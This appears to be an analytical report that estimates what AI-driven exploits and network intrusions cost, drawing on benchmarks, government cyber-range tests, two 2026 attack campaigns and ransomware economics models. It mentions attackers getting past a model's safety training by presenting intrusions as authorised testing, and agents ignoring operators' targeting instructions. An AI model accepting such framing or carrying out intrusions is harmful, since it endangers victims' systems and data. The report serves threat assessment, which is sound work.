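When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They didn't publish how much they spent, so nobody outside Anthropic can compute the cost per working exploit. If the number of attempts was the same as before, the success rate was about 90 times higher, and each working exploit cost less unless an attempt cost more than about 90 times as much.

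They did publish prices for two exploits of known flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Both exploits give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model had picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and succeeded on more than half of the 40.

Counting only the winning run distorts these prices much less than it distorts the OpenBSD figure, because more than half of the attempts succeeded. If failures cost as much as successes, including them would at most double the price of exploits like these, to under $2,000 for the first and under $4,000 for the second. But Carlini and colleagues chose the two examples to show what the model could do, so the average over all 40 attempts may be different.

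Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. If each scan cost about $20, as in OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. Counting each scan as an attempt, the rule of three then gives an expected cost of at least $20,000 per success.

### ExploitBench

Case studies show what a model achieved on the targets its developer chose to write about. Benchmarks test models on a fixed list of flaws and count the failures.

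*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The agent gets the vulnerable source code and the repair, which reveals where the flaw is. It has up to 300 turns to write an exploit, with V8's normal defences switched on.

The benchmark awards credit for 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only reaching the faulty code, and the second requires showing that the flaw has an effect, such as a crash. The third requires limited control over memory, the fourth requires control beyond V8's own sandbox, and the fifth requires running any code the attacker wants. Programs check each capability with random values, and an exploit must work in three rounds with different memory layouts.

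In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), each model made three runs per flaw with the same simple harness. In a second variant, the harness also sent reminders when the agent stalled, stopped early or came close to its limit. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them, for a total of 21 different flaws across the two variants.

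Lee and Brumley published the average cost of a run. Multiplying by 123 runs, three for each flaw, gives the total:

| Model and harness | Cost per run | Cost of 123 runs | Flaws fully exploited | Cost per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | $25,083 | 18 | $1,394 |
| Mythos Preview with reminders | $298.59 | $36,727 | 16 | $2,295 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | $6,322 | 0 | At least about $2,100 |
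| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness | About $10 | About $1,230 | 1 | About $1,230 |
| Opus 4.7 | $29.56 | $3,636 | 0 | At least about $1,200 |

The lower limits for models with no successes come from the rule of three.

Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs on a flaw it could exploit, so an attacker who would accept any exploit would pay closer to $700 per successful run. The runs with reminders added only three flaws to the first 18, at a much higher cost of about $12,200 each.

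The cost varied widely between flaws. On one, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. On each of 20 others, it failed all six runs, which cost about $1,500 per flaw at average prices. Six failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, so some of those flaws may have needed only a few more attempts.

GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded far less often than Mythos Preview, but its runs were 20 times cheaper, so its cost per exploited flaw was about the same. Its only success was on the $43 flaw, in a run that cost $17.80, though the benchmark's public scoreboard credits it with two flaws. An attacker who can use either of those two has little reason to pay for the more capable model, but GPT-5.5 is no use to an attacker who needs one of the other 39.

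The bill also depends on how the requests reach the provider. Lee and Brumley found that sending them directly cost half as much as sending them through an intermediary that lost the discount for cached input.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested far more flaws, but with standard defences switched off. Of its 898 known flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has one attempt of up to two hours to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the intended flaw.

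Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues give estimated average costs for all runs and for successful runs for every model except Mythos Preview. The last column is the average cost of a run multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of exploits.

| Model | Exploits | Average successful run | Average run | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
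| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |
| Mythos Preview | 157 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Counting only successful runs, an exploit costs a little over a third as much with Opus 4.6 as with GPT-5.5, but when failed runs are included, it costs five times as much.

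Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits to Opus 4.6's 15, but at a third of the cost each. The size of that saving is uncertain because there were so few successes. Wang and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. A time limit could have lowered Opus 4.6's cost per exploit in the same way. In a longer test, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes and almost none in the next five and a half hours. If spending rises evenly with time, a 30-minute limit would have brought its cost per exploit below $600. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours, so a short limit would have reduced its number of successes.

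An attacker may not care which flaw an exploit uses. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 210 times, often through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Counting all 210 as successes lowers its cost per success from $259 to $148.

Defences raise the cost further. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with defences on, GPT-5.5 still exploited 21 of its 120 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 45 of its 157. If defended targets cost as much to attack as undefended ones, dividing the cost of the whole benchmark by GPT-5.5's 21 exploits gives about $1,480 each.

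The results in the table also come from models without their usual safety filters, which the developers made available for the research. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had used any tools. Open-weight models avoid this obstacle. The open-weight GLM-5.1 had the highest cost per exploit in the table, but the newer GLM-5.3 lowered this to about $116 in the *DoGNAVY-Exploit* harness.

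### Where newer models stand

Later models have exceeded these results. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, and LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym without its production safeguards.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41. ExploitBench has more than one measure. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview fully exploited 51% of the flaws and averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities, or 62%. A perfect score means the same thing on both measures, but a score of 78% could mean either that a model fully exploited 78% of the flaws or that it averaged 78% of the capabilities. An ExploitGym score also depends on the time limit and on whether the defences are on.

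Scores on old flaws may also overstate a new model's ability, because the model could have seen the flaws or their exploits in its training data. OpenAI raised this concern itself and built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may be harder, but 39% is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from a flaw that has just become public.

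A score gives p but not c, so none of these results gives the price of an exploit. In another Anthropic test on repaired flaws, Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 wrote two in all. Converting those times into dollars would require the number of parallel runs and their prices.

### Can an exploit cost $2.83?

Security companies have published much lower costs. Quantro Security (2026) reported that its agents produced verified exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 disclosed flaws, or 72%, at a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes each. Quantro sells security products and released two free tools with the study, so it benefits from the attention. It has published its methodology and a dataset covering each flaw.

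The $2.83 is the median computing cost of a success, and the announcement gives no cost for the 846 failures. At a 72% success rate, failures can't add much. Counting failures, a success would cost about $3.93 if each failure also cost $2.83, and about $14.50 if each failure cost $30.

Using the median could hide more of the cost, because someone who wants many exploits pays the mean per exploit on average. If nine exploits in ten cost $3 and the tenth costs $100, the median is $3 and the mean is $12.70.

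Quantro's price also leaves out the cost of the harness, which the company developed itself. If that work cost $200,000, it would add $92 to each of the 2,183 exploits, more than 30 times the advertised price. An attacker who had to build a similar harness and needed only ten exploits would spend $20,000 per exploit on the harness. The price stays near $3 only for someone who already has a good harness or can get one for free.

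Quantro's flaws were probably much easier to exploit than those in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% of ExploitGym's flaws, with the defences off, and its successful runs cost eight times as much as Quantro's median. Lee and Brumley note that exploiting a flaw in a web application often takes a single step, while exploiting one in V8 takes a long chain of steps. Quantro's partner Loginsoft also supplied information about the vulnerabilities, which an attacker would have to gather. Loginsoft then verified the results, so its check wasn't fully independent.

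Quantro claims that a skilled researcher would typically need days or weeks to get the same result. Its median of 308,000 tokens per exploit casts doubt on this, because AISI's agents needed millions of tokens for tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Even though newer models and better harnesses need fewer tokens, many of Quantro's exploits may still have replaced less than an hour of expert work.

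Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8 that wasn't in the models' training data. Xint, which sells a tool for finding vulnerabilities, says the best model available at first failed to find the flaw after 25 hours and $350. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failure to May in one passage and to eight months before the report in another, so it's unclear how quickly the cost fell.

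The single failed search, which cost $350, is weak evidence of the earlier price. By the rule of three, it shows only that a success cost at least about $117 on average. Xint tried seven models, and the $4.24 covers only one successful search. If each model had made one attempt at that price, the total would have been about $30.

Xint also knew that there was a flaw to find. An attacker searching V8 would not know this and would have to pay for the searches that find nothing. In OpenBSD, the whole search cost about 400 times as much as the run that found the flaw. At the same ratio, $4.24 would become about $1,700, though the ratio for V8 could be much smaller or larger. Xint's figures do show that commercially available models can now cheaply find a flaw that an earlier model missed.

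### Is a proof of concept a usable exploit?

Xint's price is for finding a flaw, while Quantro's is for a "proof of concept", which can mean anything from an input that crashes a program to one that takes it over. Cheng and colleagues warn that a proof of concept may show only that an attacker can reach a flaw, not that they can use it to do harm.

Fully exploiting a flaw can cost almost 100 times as much as triggering it. In ExploitBench, the small model MiniMax M2.7 triggered six of the 41 flaws for about $95 in total, or $16 per flaw, but got no further. Full code execution with Mythos Preview cost $1,394 per flaw. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws for about $150 each and didn't fully exploit any of them.

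Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap when Mythos Preview ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories and took complete control ten times.

Even an exploit that achieves full code execution in a test isn't yet a usable weapon. Lee and Brumley don't grade whether it carries a useful payload, gets past security software, keeps its access to the machine, or works when the attacker isn't sure which version the target runs. The two Linux exploits, for example, would probably fail on a kernel built with different settings.

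Reliability is worth paying for because an attacker may get only one try at a real target. In at least one case, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. The benchmarks' cost per exploit doesn't include the extra work of making an exploit reliable, so it is a minimum for anyone who plans to use one.

### Compared with bounties and human work

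Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw against a version it has deployed, even if the flaw is already public. Lee and Brumley chose flaws that qualify for this bounty. Their cost of $1,394 per flaw is cheap compared with the bounty, but the bounty isn't a market price, and it also has to compensate researchers for the risk of failing or coming second. Researchers can collect it only if their exploit works on Google's own servers, which the benchmark doesn't test.

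A successful exploit can be worth far more than a bounty. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited in 2026. In simulation, it exploited all 12 and took $35 million. It had up to eight attempts per contract, so even at $1,000 an attempt, the test would have cost at most $96,000, or 0.3% of the proceeds.

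Comparisons with human labour are rougher. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers estimated would have taken weeks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a single 40-hour week of human work costs $4,000, more than either of the two Linux exploits. But nobody timed the experts on the same flaws, and the model's developer published the estimate.

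With less capable models, people still did part of the work. Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security company Hacktron, used Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the version of Chrome's engine inside the chat program Discord. According to iGuRu's *Anthropic Opus created a working exploit with $2.283 in tokens*, the exploit took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283 in model charges. Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends, which at $100 an hour would add $2,000 and nearly double the cost.

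## What does it cost to carry out a whole network intrusion?

On simulated networks without human defenders, the best models of 2026 have completed whole intrusions for a few hundred dollars in model charges. Real intrusions are harder to price. Published accounts of two campaigns from the summer of 2026 describe what the agents did but don't give the cost of either campaign.

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, which is rarely the one they want. They still have to explore the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, and defenders may notice them at any point.

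### Thirty-two steps to a database

In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the agent has to carry out all these stages in sequence. It starts without any passwords inside a network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps form nine milestones, so even an incomplete run shows how far the model got (McFadyen et al.).

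According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It finished 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had completed before.

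Ten runs are too few to separate these results clearly. A model with a 50% chance of finishing each run would finish three or fewer out of ten 17% of the time, and six or more 38% of the time.

A full run with Mythos Preview would cost roughly $425, though this is an estimate because AISI's reports don't give the cost. AISI put a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at about $85. AISLE's *Sovereign AI Cybersecurity Systems Are More Cost-Efficient Than Frontier Models* gives Mythos prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly five times those of a public frontier model. The estimate assumes that this factor of five applies to the whole bill. It also relies on prices from AISLE rather than Anthropic, and AISLE has a commercial interest in making frontier models look expensive.

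| Model | Completed runs | Cost of a full run | Cost per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | About $85 | At least about $330 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | About $425 (estimate) | Up to about $1,400 (estimate) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | About $425 (estimate) | Up to about $710 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not published | Unknown |

The estimates for Mythos Preview are upper estimates because successful runs end before they reach the token limit. They are also imprecise. With three successes in ten runs, the 95% interval for the first version is about $650 to $6,400. The minimum cost for Opus 4.6 assumes a success rate of about 26%, the exact 95% upper limit after ten failures in ten runs.

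Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, so on these estimates the model saves the attacker some money but not a huge amount. The larger advantage may be that the attacker doesn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime and can start ten runs at once.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network. AISI gives the agent its initial access and plants the vulnerabilities it needs. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

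### A network with better locks

AISI's next major test had stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this test, a range that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved but both Astra models solved in every completed run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

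The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent starts without passwords and must gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, excluding a twelfth run lost to a technical fault.

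The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

No completed run failed, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of one run. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, which would raise the expected cost from $168 to about $215, treating the median as the average. Both figures are well below the estimates for Mythos Preview on the easier range eight months earlier. The attacker also no longer needs the many attempts that brute force requires.

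However, the $168 doesn't cover the whole route into the company, because a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. An attacker who had to break into those machines first would have to pay for an extra step that could fail. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

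AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network's machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A real security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The simulation's lack of defenders is a smaller objection for organisations with weak protection and nobody watching the alarms.

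### The cost of being noticed

Irregular uses separate tests to measure how well an AI agent carries out long operations and how well it avoids detection. The test for long operations, *CyScenarioBench*, uses attack trees, which map the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker must achieve before each step. The agent has to plan a route and recover from its own mistakes.

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on these ten scenarios and solved nine of them at least once. But it scored only one percentage point higher on evasion, so it is hardly any better at hiding an intrusion.

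The evasion average also combines tasks with very different success rates. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once and succeeded every time in the two categories other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. More attempts may not help much with those two.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can afford to be noticed. Suppose that detection ends the campaign, while an attempt that fails unnoticed can be repeated for as long as the attacker likes. Suppose also that the evasion score is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed, and the scenario score is the chance that an unnoticed attempt succeeds. By the same reasoning as in the lockout formula, the chance of eventual success is as follows:

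| Attacker | Attempt goes unnoticed | Unnoticed attempt succeeds | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's scores | 51% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra's scores | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| Astra's evasion, perfect intrusion skill | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Sol's intrusion skill, much better evasion | 90% | 27% | 71% |

An attacker with perfect intrusion skill would still fail almost half the time, and a larger budget wouldn't help. An attacker with Sol's modest skill but good evasion would do better.

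These percentages are only an illustration, because Irregular did not measure evasion during the long scenarios. A long intrusion gives defenders more opportunities to notice it, so the chance of staying hidden could be far below 52% on a closely watched network, though it could be close to 100% on one that nobody monitors. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

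Attackers who will take any target have much less reason to worry about detection.

### Hundreds of organisations in two days

In August 2026, someone used AI agents in this way against servers running PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attackers through sensors worldwide, traced the campaign to an operator who probably speaks Russian. PaperCut had released emergency patches for the flaws on 27 August, according to SC Media, but many organisations had not installed them.

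The attacker began on 31 August with an empty workspace. Just under four hours later, an exploit worked on a real victim in Australia, and about two hours after that the attacker had full control of the victim's network. Hundreds of agents began the main campaign the next morning. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the following afternoon, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

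Getting into a server was much easier than taking over the network behind it. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 compromised servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control at only 12 organisations. These intrusions took between 5 and 144 minutes each. GreyNoise points out that the attacker hadn't yet followed up on every victim, so 12 may understate what the agents could have achieved. Still, the cost per success in this campaign would be about 37 times higher if only full control counted as success than if every compromised server did.

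GreyNoise's account doesn't separate the human's work from the agents' at every stage. The human directed the operation and supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns. At one point the system stopped and prompted for permission to continue. AI helped develop and test the exploits on a private imitation of a victim's network. The agents then carried out the mass attack, during which the system found and fixed a bug in its own tools.

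The agents didn't always follow their instructions about which countries to avoid. By GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on the list. An operator who avoids certain countries for fear of the local police would count such mistakes as a drawback of using agents, separate from the money spent.

GreyNoise gives no cost for the campaign. It identifies the model only as one of DeepSeek's, running in OpenAI's Codex harness. AISI estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per 100 million tokens. If the attacker had used 1,000 agents that each processed 100 million tokens at that price, the total would have been $1,190, or about $3 for each identified organisation and $99 for each one that the attacker fully controlled.

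The numbers of agents and tokens in this calculation are guesses, and the total excludes the operator's time, rented servers and the tools left over from earlier work. The success rate is unknown because GreyNoise doesn't say how many servers the agents attacked in all. At least one attempt failed because a commercial web firewall protected the target.

The income is also unknown. Compromising 395 organisations brings in no money until somebody sells the access, steals data or demands ransoms, and GreyNoise couldn't tell which of these the operator planned to do.

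### One government, twelve waves

On 12 August 2026, the AI company Dream described an intrusion into the systems of an Asian government, which press reports identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found a 160-megabyte archive of the attackers' files that documented the intrusion.

According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers worked in 12 waves over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents running at once, each with its own target or technique. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the intrusion spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

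OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes agents that searched for weaknesses, attacked them and used the results to improve the next wave. People first had to build and adjust the system. They combined two freely available agent frameworks and got past the model's safety training by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, stressed that a system that works at this level takes more effort than just running a model.

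That preparation adds less to the cost per target when a campaign has many targets. Suppose it took a skilled person two weeks, or $8,000 at $100 an hour. In the print-server campaign, it would add only about $20 for each of the 395 organisations. An attacker targeting a single government would spend the full $8,000 on that one target, though they could reuse the system in a second campaign.

None of these accounts gives the actual cost. TechRadar notes that Dream didn't identify the model, so even a rough estimate from token prices is impossible. The evidence for the campaign Dream reported is also weaker than for the print-server campaign, which a second security company, Blackpoint, observed separately. No victim has confirmed Dream's report, and Dream published no technical traces that other researchers could check. The report also contradicts itself on whether the attackers installed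 backdoors, which are hidden ways back in.

### Where the $50 attack comes from

A much lower price has circulated since January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that agents had completed sophisticated security challenges for under $50. According to the article, the same work would typically cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did it. The figures come from a study by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz.

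Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes how Wiz and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten small websites they had built. Each site had a flag hidden behind one weakness modelled on a real incident. All three models solved the same nine challenges. Counting the cost of failed runs, six of the nine cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

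The upper ends of these ranges add up to $36 for all nine, so "under $50" is probably the price of the whole set. The human figure seems to come from bug bounties. The study lists bounties for eight of the ten original incidents. They total $92,300, or $80,300 without the $12,000 bounty for the one challenge that no model solved.

Like Google's bounty for V8 exploits, these sums don't measure the cost of the work. An experienced tester solved the challenges before the models did, but the study doesn't report how long the tester took, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the agents were than a person doing the same task.

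The challenges are also much smaller than an intrusion. Each agent was given one website and had to exploit one weakness on it. Wiz and Irregular then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and let them choose where to look. The agents found fewer flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still no more than about $10. The price covers only the model, not developing the agent, adapting it to a target or paying anyone who supervises it.

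Costs have been similarly low for later models given little guidance. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in a set for less than $20 in total. In RAND's earlier study, people almost never solved the harder ones, even with AI assistance.

Wiz and Irregular also had an agent investigate a real incident, to find out how somebody had broken into a company's server. The agent spent about an hour and around 500 tool calls on three starting points from an initial search, and found nothing. A human investigator, who had watched it fail, ignored the starting points, ran a broader search and found the opening in about five minutes. Five minutes of labour at $100 an hour costs about $8.

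## Where do human labour and access still cost more than computing?

In ransomware and fraud, people's working time has usually cost attackers more than computing. Someone has to negotiate with victims and turn their payments into money that is safe to spend. A fraudster who sends a thousand cheap messages has to deal with everyone who answers. Access to a capable model or a victim's network can also be expensive.

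### The full cost of a success

The formula c/p counts only what the attacker pays for computing. Suppose that each attempt also requires human labour costing w and access costing a, for instance for a new account or a way into a network. The expected cost of a success is then

(c + w + a)/p + h + F/N

where h is the cost of work that arises only after a success, such as laundering a ransom. F is the fixed cost of preparation, such as building a harness, and N is the number of successes over which the attacker can spread it, as with Quantro's harness. The attacker pays c, w and a on every attempt, so failures multiply all three.

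For example, an attempt might cost $1 in computing, $6 in labour and $3 in access, and succeed 5% of the time. Without h and F, a success costs $200 on average.

| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 5% | $200 |
| Free computing | $9 | 5% | $180 |
| Half the labour | $7 | 5% | $140 |
| Twice the success rate | $10 | 10% | $100 |
| Three times the computing, no labour | $6 | 5% | $120 |

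Computing is a tenth of the total cost here, so making it free would save a tenth. Cheaper computing can save more only if the attacker uses it to raise the success rate or to replace people. In the last row, the agent works for longer but needs no human help. Computing is then half the total cost, and halving token prices again would save $30 per success, compared with $10 at the start.

### When does an attack pay?

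An attack worth V to the attacker is worthwhile on average if V is greater than the full cost per success. When the attacker wants something other than money, as when a government wants another country's secrets, V is the most the attacker would pay for it.

The cost of labour and access also limits how many attempts are worth making. In the model by Ebel and Mitra, an attacker who fixes the number of attempts in advance never plans to spend more than 1/e of the prize, or about 37%. The attacker plans to spend less than this on easier targets, which need less, and on harder ones, which don't justify as much. For a $1,000 prize, this limit allows up to 368 attempts at $1 each, but only about 37 if labour and access raise the price of an attempt to $10.

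Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, calculates the break-even point for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them. Galinkin puts the cost of an attack at $4,200, made up of $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to machines in the United States and $800 for a month's use of a loader, a small program that installs other malware.

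The attack brings in money only if it encrypts the data, which happens 54% of the time, and the victim then pays, which 56% do. The chance of both is 0.54 × 0.56, or 30.24%. The break-even ransom is therefore

$4,200/0.3024 = $13,889

Average ransom payments at the time were $170,404 by one estimate and $312,493 by another, so the expected profit per attack was about $47,000 or $90,000. Galinkin calculates an expected profit of about $171,000 from the higher payment, but leaves out the 54%.

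With the lower average ransom, halving each input has these effects:

| Change | Break-even ransom | Expected profit per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,889 | $47,330 |
| Half the cost of an attack | $6,944 | $49,430 |
| Half as many attacks encrypt the data | $27,778 | $21,565 |
| Half as many victims pay | $27,778 | $21,565 |
| Half the average ransom | $13,889 | $21,565 |

Halving the attacker's costs raises profit by only 4%, while halving any of the other inputs cuts profit by more than half. Galinkin therefore recommends that governments encourage off-site backups, which let victims refuse to pay. At the lower average ransom, attacks would stay profitable as long as at least 4.6% of the victims whose data was encrypted paid.

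The method is more useful than the figures. The $3,000 was the highest price in a market where the median ransomware product cost $10.50, and the $400 bought access to a thousand machines. The 56% comes from a Kaspersky report on consumers, but the ransom figures are for organisations. Most importantly, the $4,200 excludes the cost of the attackers' time.

### How many attacks can ten people carry out?

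The nonprofit SaferAI treated working time as a limit when it modelled a ransomware group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) first describes the group operating with little or no AI. The group rents its ransomware from a larger criminal organisation and breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through software they haven't updated. It hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

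Murray and colleagues estimated how many attacks the group attempts in a year by looking for what keeps it from attempting more. They concluded that money doesn't limit the number. Many tools are free, other hardware and software costs a few thousand dollars a month, and the ransomware provider takes a share of the ransoms instead of charging for each attempt. Victims aren't scarce either, since there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized companies and many are slow to install updates.

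That leaves the group's working hours. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days

which they rounded up to five. Four of the ten people look after tools and infrastructure. The other six have time for six attacks a week, but Murray and colleagues halved this number because people have to wait for one another and a small group would struggle to manage so many attacks. Three attacks a week make about 150 a year.

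They also estimated the number in two other ways, using a 10% chance that an attack succeeds technically and a 30% chance that the victim then pays:

| Starting point | Calculation | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Working capacity | Three attacks a week | 150 |
| Past successes | Three or four successful attacks per person a year, at a 10% success rate | 350 |
| Income and motivation | Twelve paid ransoms a year, with 3% of attacks leading to payment | 400 |

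Murray and colleagues settled on an estimate of 200 attacks, with a range of 75 to 500, giving the most weight to working capacity. The uncertainty is large because criminals' failed attacks leave few records. Halving the weekly number also makes a large difference, since the first method would otherwise give about 300 attacks, close to the results of the other two.

At 200 attacks a year, the group collects about six ransoms. The cost of collecting each one depends mainly on the price of labour. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that some ransomware groups spend $100,000 a month, though they doubt how well it fits a group like this one. At that rate, each attack costs the group $6,000 and each ransom it collects costs $200,000, twice what the victim pays. If each member earns $30,000 a year, Murray and colleagues' figure for a Russian specialist, and tools cost $5,000 a month, those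 costs fall to $1,800 and $60,000. The provider takes about 20% of a $100,000 ransom, which leaves the group $80,000, enough to make a profit at the lower cost.

Tools account for 5% of the group's spending in the first case and 17% in the second, so making them free would save very little. Murray and colleagues put the price of a bought exploit at $10,000 to $50,000. At the lower price, an agent that writes an exploit for $1,400 would save $8,600, which is only $43 per attack if the group uses the exploit in all 200 attacks.

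Agents can save much more by taking over the work itself. The group spends much of the five days moving through the victim's network and finding its backups, and agents already do similar work on simulated networks. If agents reduced the human work to one day per attack, the group could attempt about 780 attacks a year, by the same calculation. If each attack used $168 of computing, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range, the cost of a paid ransom would fall from $60,000 to about $21,000. Computing would make up over a quarter of that cost.

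This assumes that the success and payment rates stay the same and that the rest of the group can handle the extra work. At 780 attacks a year, the group would have to negotiate with 78 victims, compared with 15 at its original capacity of 150 attacks.

### The work left after a break-in

Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that few malicious programs produce cash. Thieves may steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen money on. Herley counts an attack as a failure if the attacker has a working password but can't move the money irreversibly.

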